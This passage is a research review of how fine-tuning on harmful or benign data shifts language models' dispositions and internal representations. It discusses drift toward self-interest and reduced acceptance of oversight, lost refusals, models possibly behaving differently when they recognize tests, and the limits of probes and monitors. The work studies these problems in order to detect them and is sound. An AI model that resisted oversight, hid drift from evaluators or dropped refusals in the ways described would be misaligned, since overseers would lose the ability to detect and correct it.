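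Part of the variation between languages may come from the judge. Hawkins and colleagues translated the answers back into English before judging them. In samples of 100 answers per language, the translation preserved the meaning of 99% in Hindi but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. They argue that a rough translation is usually enough to tell whether a model complied. That seems fair for a plain refusal, but less so for an answer that was already partly incoherent.

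Testing only the languages in the training data can also miss increases in the flagged rate. When Nikkumbh and colleagues removed all the Korean examples from training, the flagged rate in Korean still rose to about 18%. It also rose by 11.7 points in Thai, which was never in the training data. Nobody has checked the guard's accuracy in Thai, so a native reader needs to check the responses before anyone relies on that number.

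## A calibrated test in which answers stayed the same while internal states moved

Even a careful comparison of two models' answers can miss a large change in what fine-tuning has taught one of them. The clearest example comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which reports tests of two chat models fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned step by step before answering, its answers on the main test were almost the same whether all the training advice had been correct or three-quarters of it had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, those two versions gave very different answers.

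Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, and "drift" for a change in them. Before looking for drift, he measured how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed. That makes his findings of "no change" much easier to interpret than most.

### Known doses of bad advice

Every version of the medical training set had the same 6,000 questions, with one answer each. Kaplan varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which he calls the dose. Training on bad advice is a convenient way to cause drift on purpose because it affects a model well beyond the subject of the advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in any of several fields, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle.

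Qwen received ten doses from 1% to 100%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase, received doses of 75%, 90% and 100%. The control for each was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. Comparing the other versions with this control rather than the original model separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

There were three sets of questions:

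| Question set | Answer that counts as aligned | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Declines resources, access or influence that the task doesn't need | 30 questions in 6 wordings each |
| Oversight | Accepts being stopped or modified | 30 questions in 6 wordings each |
| Harmful requests | Refuses | 35 questions in 1 wording each |

The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a public benchmark for model safety. A judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled every answer, and hedged answers counted as not aligned. Drift is the fine-tuned model's percentage of aligned answers minus the control's.

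### Two samples of the same model

Every model answered every question twice. Let *J*(*y*) be 1 if the judge labels answer *y* as aligned and 0 otherwise. The two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ come from the same model with the same settings, so

$$\mathbb{E}[J(y_1) - J(y_2)] = 0,$$

however bad the judge is. Any difference between the two samples is therefore noise. Kaplan calls this the null test. He first used it in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

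On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance alone should produce.

The null test compares only answers from the same version of a model, so it can't detect a judge that misreads one model's answers more often than another's, as the guard in Nikkumbh and colleagues' Korean test did. Kaplan nevertheless cites it as direct evidence that a judge's biases cancel when the judge rates a model before and after a change. It is more reassuring that a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found much the same differences when it rated the answers from 1 to 7.

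Kaplan also used the null test to find the sources of noise. On self-interest, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance in a comparison, and the judge for 2% to 16%. The rest came from real differences between the two models that varied from question to question. Even a perfectly consistent judge would have narrowed the intervals by only about 8% (√0.84 ≈ 0.92), so adding questions is a better way to gain precision. The judge's share measures only how inconsistently it scores the same answer, so it excludes any mistake the judge makes every time.

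### Pairing answers and resampling questions

Each comparison pairs the two models' answers to the same wording of the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this helps. If *A* and *B* are two models' scores on a question, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B).$$

Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the covariance is usually positive and the difference is less noisy than with separate sets of questions. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from randomness in the models' answers, and that averaging several answers per question can greatly reduce this noise.

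A model that accepts extra access in one wording of a question will probably accept it in the other five, so the six answers are not independent evidence. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions. A program draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the drift from all the answers to those questions. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

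The similarity between wordings multiplied the variance of some comparisons by about three, so 360 pairs of answers gave only as much information as about 120 independent pairs. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

### How large a change "no change" could hide

The smallest detectable drift is the change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. It equals about 2.8 standard errors. These are values in percentage points for three comparisons that found little or no drift:

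| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

The self-interest test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its results vary less. The variance of a yes-or-no result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.048 at 95% but 0.233 at Llama's 63%. The harmful-request test is the closest of the three to most studies of refusal, but it is also the least sensitive and could easily miss a 10-point drop.

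Failing to detect a change is also different from showing that any change is small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard remedy, which is to choose the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within it on both sides of zero. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains this interval, called the equivalence bound. Two results that fell short of statistical significance show why it is useful:

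| Self-interest comparison with the control | Drift | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

Only the first is good evidence that little changed. Lakens recommends choosing the threshold before collecting data. Kaplan didn't fix his 5-point threshold in advance, but readers can compare the bounds with their own threshold.

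The bound of 2.9 points is probably somewhat too narrow. Kaplan ran most of the reasoning-enabled doses on different rented servers from the control, and the original Qwen's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Allowing for that in full would widen the bound to about 6 points, which is still small compared with the change that appeared when he switched reasoning off.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

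Here are the drifts in self-interest, in percentage points, next to internal readings for power-seeking, the trait closest to self-interest. The readings are percentages of the shift at the 100% dose.

| Harmful share | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning | Llama | Qwen's internal reading | Llama's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | | 20% | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | | 49% | |
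| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% | |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% | 100% |

With reasoning, Qwen's answers hardly changed until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but without it they became steadily worse as that percentage increased. A second model trained on the 75% mixture with a different random seed gave a similar result with reasoning, a drift of −2.3 points.

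The gap was just as large on medical questions, the subject of the training data. The 75% model gave harmful answers to 2% of 240 new medical questions with reasoning and to 42% without it. Both figures are probably too low, because the judge recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful. On the HarmBench requests, DeepSeek's average rating was the same for the 75% model and the control when they answered with reasoning, but 1.43 points lower for the 75% model when they answered without it.

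These labels don't record that Qwen, when reasoning, had become more likely to run out of tokens before answering. The original model almost never used up its 8,000 tokens, while the control did so at least once on 30% of the questions and the 100% model on 40%. Kaplan discarded such attempts and asked again, up to three times. In a later experiment, he cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer that followed. The 75% model then scored 4.4 points below the control, a small but detectable drift. So some of the apparent stability in the main experiment may have come from discarding the longest reasoning.

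### How the internal readings work

Kaplan took the readings with code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). For each of seven traits, the code gives the original model system prompts that encourage the trait and others that oppose it. It records the internal state at the last token before the answer, averages the states for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction *d*.

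The next step is to run 115 neutral prompts through the fine-tuned model and the control and average the internal states of each, giving *h_f* and *h_c*. The reading is the distance between the two averages along the trait's direction:

$$\Delta s = (h_f - h_c) \cdot d$$

For Qwen at 75% harmful, the power-seeking reading and the drift in answers without reasoning had each reached 71% of their full size. At 50%, the reading had reached 49% and the drift 35%. For Llama at 75%, the reading had made 94% of its full shift but the answers only about 61%, though Kaplan describes both as near their full shift. Both moved further from the control at 100%. The Llama results include no harmful shares between 0% and 75%, so they can't show whether the answers and the reading rose together.

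These directions contain information about harmful training. Nghiem and colleagues used them to build a monitor that missed 1.8% of the misaligned versions in its main test, while monitors built on random directions missed 43.9%. But a shift along a direction named "power-seeking" doesn't mean a model has started to seek power. Training Qwen only on correct advice, as a control, shifted this reading by roughly double the additional shift that harmful content caused, yet the control's answers were no more self-interested than the original model's. In another of their experiments, benign fine-tuning moved Llama's readings 72% as far as harmful fine-tuning on the same questions did.

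Readings from two models trained on the same data with different seeds differed by 16% of the full power-seeking shift, so the 20% reading at the lowest dose in the table barely exceeds the variation between training runs.

Comparing the readings with Qwen's reasoned answers poses a bigger difficulty, because Kaplan took all the readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything. The readings show that fine-tuning changed how the model processes a prompt, but not what its internal states look like after several hundred tokens of reasoning. The answers without reasoning are the stronger evidence that the model had learned something harmful, because they show the change in behaviour directly.

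### Short and meaningless reasoning

Very little reasoning removed most of the drift. Kaplan let Qwen reason for a limited number of tokens and then inserted the marker that ends its reasoning. At 75% harmful, the drift in self-interest was 21 points with no reasoning, 5 points with up to 256 tokens and 2 points with up to 1,024. The limit cut off the model's reasoning in 87% of the 256-token runs. At 100% harmful, 256 tokens removed about half of the 40-point drift, and raising the limit above 1,024 tokens removed no more of it.

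To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Kaplan replaced it with 256 tokens of filler. An early attempt used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip. He switched to a row of dots and a repeated sentence about thinking carefully, which didn't distract the model:

| Text before the answer | Drift at 75% harmful | Drift at 100% harmful |
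|---|---|---|
| None | −22.9 | −38.5 |
| Repeated dots | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| Repeated sentence | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| The model's own reasoning, up to 256 tokens | −4.7 | −17.5 |

The model's own reasoning clearly removed more drift than filler did. The evidence that filler removed any drift is weaker, because the difference between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan added all four after seeing the data.

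The size of the gap between the two settings is also uncertain. Without reasoning, the same 75% model scored 30, 21 and 23 points below the control in three experiments. All three differences are far larger than any drift measured after the model reasoned freely.

### Possible reasons for the difference

One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason first. Other fine-tuned models also show little of what they have learned until a prompt resembles their training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Switching off Qwen's reasoning may likewise have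 made the test more like its training.

Another possibility is that reasoning lets the model's earlier safety training override what it has just learned, which would explain why real reasoning works better than dots. Kaplan also checked whether the model was planning something bad and then writing an acceptable answer. In the 75% model, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. The check is rough because nobody had validated the judge on reasoning, but it found no sign of deliberate concealment.

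Part of the effect is that scores can't rise above 100%. Reasoning raised the control's share of aligned answers from 87.8% to 96.6%, which multiplied the odds of an aligned answer by about 3.9. If reasoning had multiplied the odds by the same factor for the 75% model, its share of aligned answers would have risen from about 57% to about 84%. The gap between the models would then have shrunk from 30 points to about 12, even if reasoning had no special effect on the harmful training. The observed gap with reasoning was about 1 point, so by this calculation the ceiling could explain more than half of the reduction, but not all of it.

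### Why similar answers did not mean an unchanged mechanism

A developer who tested the 75% model only with reasoning could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed. The test could detect fairly small drifts in self-interest, two kinds of judge found no difference from the control, and a second training run gave a similar result. But changing one setting would have exposed a drift of 20 to 30 points. Adding questions or using a better judge would have made the original result more precise without revealing that drift.

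The part of the model that guides its answers after reasoning might have survived the harmful training almost intact. Similar answers with reasoning would then be a fair sign that the mechanism is intact in that setting, and would mislead only about the model as a whole. The study doesn't rule this out, because it includes no internal readings after reasoning. But developers often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save time and money, and most people wouldn't call a safety mechanism intact if it worked in only one setting.

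These results come from two small models trained on data chosen to cause harm, and most doses had only one training run, so they can't show how often benign fine-tuning produces such a hidden change. The controls, whose training was benign, give a hint. Without reasoning, the refusal rate of Qwen's control on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original model's. With reasoning, it was 9 points lower, which is within the noise. Kaplan hadn't planned this comparison and the question set is small, but reasoning may also hide the ordinary loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found.

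Reasoning doesn't always make answers safer, either. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that switching it on made Qwen3 models of every size tested give more harmful answers to 2,000 harmful prompts. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that it made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. A developer therefore needs to test both settings, since either could produce the worse behaviour. According to *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), models with a reasoning switch only partly stop reasoning when a user turns it off. Any leftover reasoning would probably have made Qwen's two settings look more alike.

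### What an overall score missed

Averaging over several kinds of behaviour can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested the 100% model on seven dimensions of alignment, including honesty and resistance to flattery. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the change could not be distinguished from noise. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight, although the oversight result was borderline.

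If all seven dimensions counted equally, two drops of that size would lower the average by only about 5 points, and small gains elsewhere could offset much of that loss. The same could happen in a refusal test that averages over many categories of harm.

Picking the two largest changes out of seven tends to exaggerate them, because some of their size is luck. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiments. The drop in self-interest shrank to 12 points but remained clear. He treats the oversight results with reasoning as only suggestive.

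### Whether the models recognized the test

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its answers may look unchanged for that reason alone. Kaplan's questions are fairly easy to recognize as test questions. Two judges rated how likely each one was to come from a test rather than a real user, and their ratings averaged about 6 out of 7.

He found no sign that this produced the results. Across the 30 self-interest questions, the ones that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is fairly weak evidence, because nearly all the questions looked like tests and he had no questions from real users to compare them with.

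Kaplan also counted how often the models mentioned being tested in their reasoning. The original model and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of questions. The rate rose to 75% when he put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the original model's prompt, but the model's self-interest answers stayed within about 1 point of those it gave after 100 correct exchanges. Frequent mentions of being tested were therefore not accompanied by measurable drift.

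However, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six models' internal states differed somewhat between test prompts and ordinary conversations. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that the model had noticed the test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would give one. The problem may be greater for the strongest models, which can often tell when they are being evaluated, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Kaplan didn't test a model that hides drift on purpose. He suggests that the available defences are questions drawn unpredictably from real use, along with readings of the model's internal states.

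## Reading harmfulness inside 138 fine-tuned models

Kaplan read his models' internal states only at the last token before the answer. In a November 2026 study of benign fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues read the internal states of 138 fine-tuned models at two places in the same prompt. At the end of the user's request, the states still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they did in the original models. A few tokens later, just before the answer, the separation had shrunk, generally most in the models that had lost the most refusals.

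### A classifier that stays fixed

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It takes a model's internal state *h*, a list of several thousand numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A high score *s* counts as harmful and a low one as harmless. To find the weights, Cao and colleagues gave each original model 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, recorded its internal states, and fitted a separate logistic regression probe for every layer. They tested the probes on another 288 requests of each kind. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Dolly and Alpaca.

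They then froze the probes, applying the same weights and threshold to every fine-tuned model. Fitting a new probe to each model would have been a more lenient test, because a new probe can find information that fine-tuning has moved to a different direction. A frozen probe works only if the information is still laid out as it was in the original model. A developer who built a monitor for the original model and left it running after an update would also be using a frozen probe.

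### Before and after the chat template

Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking. The markers after the request signal the start of the model's answer. Cao and colleagues read the model's internal states at the request's last token and at the template's last token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. At both positions, the model has the whole request available.

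They chose these two token positions because of an earlier paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so it's hard to tell whether a state represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions. When a model answered a harmful request, its state at the request's last token resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but its state at the template's last token resembled those for harmless requests it answered. When a model refused a harmless request, its state resembled those for harmless requests it answered at the request's last token, and those for harmful requests it refused at the template's last token.

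So the states seem to group by the request's content at the end of the request, and by the coming response at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also tested this by steering the models. They asked a model whether a request for a cake recipe could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to its states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not change it.

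### Which fine-tunes lost refusals

Cao and colleagues started from eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B and four Qwen3 models. One of the Qwen3 models is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on each of five datasets, with three random seeds and 1,600 examples per run, which produced 120 models. They also fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on three of the datasets, which produced another 18.

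They describe a fine-tune as having weakened refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 models. For the seven models that are not mixtures of experts, the LoRA results depended heavily on the training data:

| Dataset | Content | Fine-tunes that weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 18 of 21 |
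| Code-Alpaca | Programming tasks | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The three GSM8K cases were all versions of OLMo. Compliance also varied by seed. After training on Code-Alpaca, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1% of harmful requests with one seed and 35.8% with another. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, with compliance rates between 41% and 84%.

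Two language models judged the answers, and nobody checked their labels by hand. The judges agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA models and 93.3% of those from the fully fine-tuned models, whose text was less fluent. The judges could share a bias, so the exact rates based on their labels are uncertain.

### No loss at the end of the request

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks requests. If *n_h* harmful requests have scores *s_i* and *n_b* harmless ones have scores *s_j*, it is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request scores higher:

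$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_h n_b}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

At the request's last token, the AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tuned models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests form 82,944 pairs, so even the worst model had only about 108 pairs in the wrong order.

When the ranking is this good, AUROC can't show whether the two groups have moved closer together. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured their separation, *d′*, which is the difference between the mean scores divided by the typical spread within a group. Retention is the fine-tuned model's separation as a share of the original's:

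$$d' = \frac{\bar s_h - \bar s_b}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_f}{d'_o}$$

Suppose the two groups are 10 standard deviations apart in the original model and 4 apart in the fine-tuned one. Retention is then 0.4, a large loss, but if the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC falls only from practically 1 to about 0.998.

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13. The Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests had a retention of 1.03. Across all the models, retention at this position was almost unrelated to how much harmful compliance had risen (rank correlation 0.16).

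In the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, a request's state typically moved by about half the distance between the original model's average harmful and harmless states. The frozen threshold still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly, so most of this movement must have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score. Measuring only how far the states moved would have shown a substantial change, although the harmfulness score was nearly the same.

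### A loss just before the answer

At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. Retention tended to be lower in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138. Among the fine-tunes of each of the eight original models, every one that weakened refusal had lower retention than every one that didn't, though for OLMo the gap was only from 0.45 to 0.46.

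The scores of harmful requests moved toward those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. In models where refusal weakened, the gap between the two means shrank to a median of 0.53 times its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the measured retention.

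In these models, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The AUROC was still at least 0.981, so the probe ranked nearly all harmful requests above harmless ones, but many harmful requests now scored below the threshold.

Part of the link with refusal is nearly automatic. The original models refused most of the harmful requests and presumably answered most of the harmless ones, so a probe fitted just before the answer learns to predict refusal about as much as harmfulness. The model also computes its first word from the state at this position, so a switch from "I can't" to a numbered plan almost always means the state has changed. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict new first words from this position, so the state should change somewhat even if safety isn't involved.

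Cao and colleagues checked for such general change with a probe unrelated to harm, which tested whether a request was longer than the median for its group. This probe kept almost all of its separation at the end of the request, but at the end of the template its retention fell to 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where refusal weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs the end-of-template position in general. But the harmfulness probe lost much more than the length probe when refusal weakened, and less when it held, which is the study's best evidence that the harmfulness probe's loss is related to refusal in particular.

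In five of the eight models, the two groups of fine-tunes had already diverged halfway through the layers, so the change isn't confined to the last layers, where the model settles on its next word. The change also comes early in training. Among the first-seed LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 updates, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A developer could therefore use the probe as an early warning, although the order of events doesn't prove that the change in the states causes the loss of refusals.

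### One request after two kinds of training

The request for instructions on robbing a bank shows the same pattern in a single example. Cao and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1.01 after training on math problems, and 0.52 after training on Alpaca. The model trained on math still refused the request, while the one trained on Alpaca wrote a plan for the robbery. At the end of the request, the probe classified it as harmful in all three versions.

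Three other requests to the same Alpaca-trained model show that the score isn't a simple switch. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning:

| Subject of the request | End of the request | End of the template | Fine-tuned model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Lists tools |
| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses |
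| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Advises against it |

The model declined the request about bacteria at a score of 0.30 but complied with the one about bank robbery at 0.52, so no single threshold on this score predicts every answer.

On average, though, the harmful requests that a model answered had moved further than those it refused, with a median score of 0.39 compared with 0.62. Cao and colleagues also tested whether the original model's scores could have predicted which harmful requests would be answered. The scores were poor predictors, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.68, so most of the answered requests were not borderline cases from the start.

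### Other probes and other prompts

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways. The table gives median retention, with the fine-tunes that weakened refusal first and the others second:

| Test | End of the request | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| New linear probe fitted to each model | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
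| Pairs of requests with equal word counts | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
| Matched safe and unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |

A new probe recovered about half of the separation that the frozen probe had lost before the answer. That half was still in the states but arranged differently, and no linear probe fitted in this way could recover the rest. The nonlinear probe, a small neural network, did somewhat better than the frozen linear one but also lost a lot of the separation.

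The XSTest results give the weakest support for the contrast between the two positions. XSTest pairs safe questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. The gap before the answer is much smaller on these prompts, and in two models it is reversed. Median retention was 0.94 where refusal weakened and 0.91 where it held in Qwen3-8B, and 1.01 and 0.96 in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning may have lowered the scores of both kinds of prompt in these models, which would leave the distance between them unchanged. Cao and colleagues don't test that explanation.

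The results on unseen sources matter most for the claim that nothing was lost at the end of the request. The researchers compared harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench with ordinary ones from No Robots and OpenAssistant, none of which they had used to fit the probes. In models whose refusal weakened, retention at the request fell to 0.84. The AUROC dropped by at most 0.07, but it was only 0.83 to 0.96 in the original models. The near-perfect results in the main experiment therefore partly reflect the prompt collections used there.

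### What the probe may be detecting

A probe can separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of harmless ones without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that only count words and short phrases in the text on the kinds of data that probe studies use. Their accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The researchers then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had correctly classified 99.5% of its original test prompts mislabelled about 79% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmful.

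Punctuation is a particular concern at the request's last token, because that token may be a punctuation mark. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that final punctuation alone nearly separates AdvBench from Alpaca, and removed it before fitting any probes. Cao and colleagues don't mention removing it. Matching requests by length, as they did in one check, wouldn't remove this difference.

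If the frozen probe partly detects punctuation or phrasing, its success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the model still represents harmfulness. Benign training is unlikely to remove information about whether a sentence ended in a full stop, so this part of the score would survive even if the representation of harmfulness did not. This makes the 0.84 from unseen sources a better guide to how much survived than the 1.03 from the main test. The XSTest figure of 0.96 is also reassuring, because many of the safe and unsafe prompts in that test share the same alarming words.

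Cao and colleagues report no baseline from a classifier that uses only the text, which would show how much the internal states add. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends reporting this baseline beside every probe. Its probes did clearly better than a text-only classifier on XSTest but had a much smaller advantage on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

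The choice of prompts also affects whether a developer could use the request probe as a monitor. With the original threshold, it flagged only 27% to 51% of the unseen harmful requests in the original models. At the end of the template, it flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless OR-Bench requests. Fine-tuning may leave the monitor working about as well as before, but it already didn't work very well on unfamiliar requests.

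### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a model's states. For example, a probe can read the length of a request from the original models' states just before the answer with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but this doesn't mean that the models refuse requests because of their length. Cao and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models use what the harmfulness probe detects.

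Models that never learned to refuse also pass this kind of test. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pretrained models with their aligned versions. They found that harmfulness could already be decoded before alignment, and that alignment did not systematically make it easier to decode. In all 18 pairs, the aligned version scored higher on a measure of how strongly the model's layers push the next word toward refusal on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones.

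That measure turns the state at each layer into scores for the next token, compares the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words, and records how much each part of the layer changes the balance between them. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part, which transforms each token's state separately. The MLP parts produced most of the shift toward refusal. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLP parts' positive contributions before alignment and 64% after it. Cao and colleagues likewise found the greatest loss of separation in the MLP outputs at the template's last token.

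Harmfulness can also be read in models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Llorente-Saguer tested small models from four families in three versions: pretrained, aligned, and aligned with the refusal direction removed from the weights. A harmfulness direction fitted to each version worked almost equally well in all three, and removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. So a developer can't use a reading of harmfulness to check whether the refusal mechanism is still there.

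The request readings are evidence against one explanation for the lost refusals, that fine-tuning made the models unable to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. If it had, the probe should have failed, especially in the most compliant models, but it didn't. Zhao and colleagues found the same in models trained directly to accept harmful requests, whose internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. The models therefore seem to lose refusals somewhere between recognizing a harmful request and starting the answer, as Guo and colleagues proposed. But the probes can't show that the surviving distinction ever caused the original refusals. Showing that would require changing the models' internal states and observing how their answers change.

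### A smaller study that points the same way

*DataShield*, which ranks benign training examples by risk, also analyzes the internal states of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before and after benign fine-tuning. It derives two directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first runs from the average state for harmful prompts to the average for harmless ones. The second, a compliance direction, runs from the average state during refusals to the average during harmful answers. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost at right angles.

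After benign fine-tuning, the model's states for a separate set of harmful prompts shifted slightly toward the harmless side and much further in the compliance direction. In a two-dimensional plot of these states, harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups. *DataShield* concludes that the model still recognized harmful prompts but had become more compliant in general.

The conclusion agrees with Cao and colleagues' findings, but the evidence for it is weaker. The paper doesn't state that the two directions had the same length in this comparison, and a shift looks larger when measured along a longer direction. A plot also doesn't reveal a partial loss of separation, since two groups can move closer together and still look distinct.

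The link between the compliance direction and behaviour is better supported. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest predicted shift in that direction, the model gave harmful answers to 91% of the test prompts. After training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples, the rate was 2%, below the original model's 12.75%.

### Unchanged or changed, depending on the reading

In the Ministral model whose compliance with harmful requests rose from 24.3% to 91.7% after fine-tuning, the similarity score depended heavily on where researchers measured it. Retention was 1.03 at the end of the request, which would suggest the model was unchanged, but 0.45 just before the answer. Averaging the two positions, or reporting only one, would hide either the surviving distinction or the lost refusals.

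The result depends on the statistic as well as the position. In Gemma-3, Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the pretrained model to the aligned one. Its AUROC was 0.922, only 0.057 below that of a direction fitted to the aligned model, which suggests that the direction was mostly preserved. But at a threshold strict enough to flag just 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 17.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 75.1% for the fitted direction, so it would be nearly useless as an alarm.

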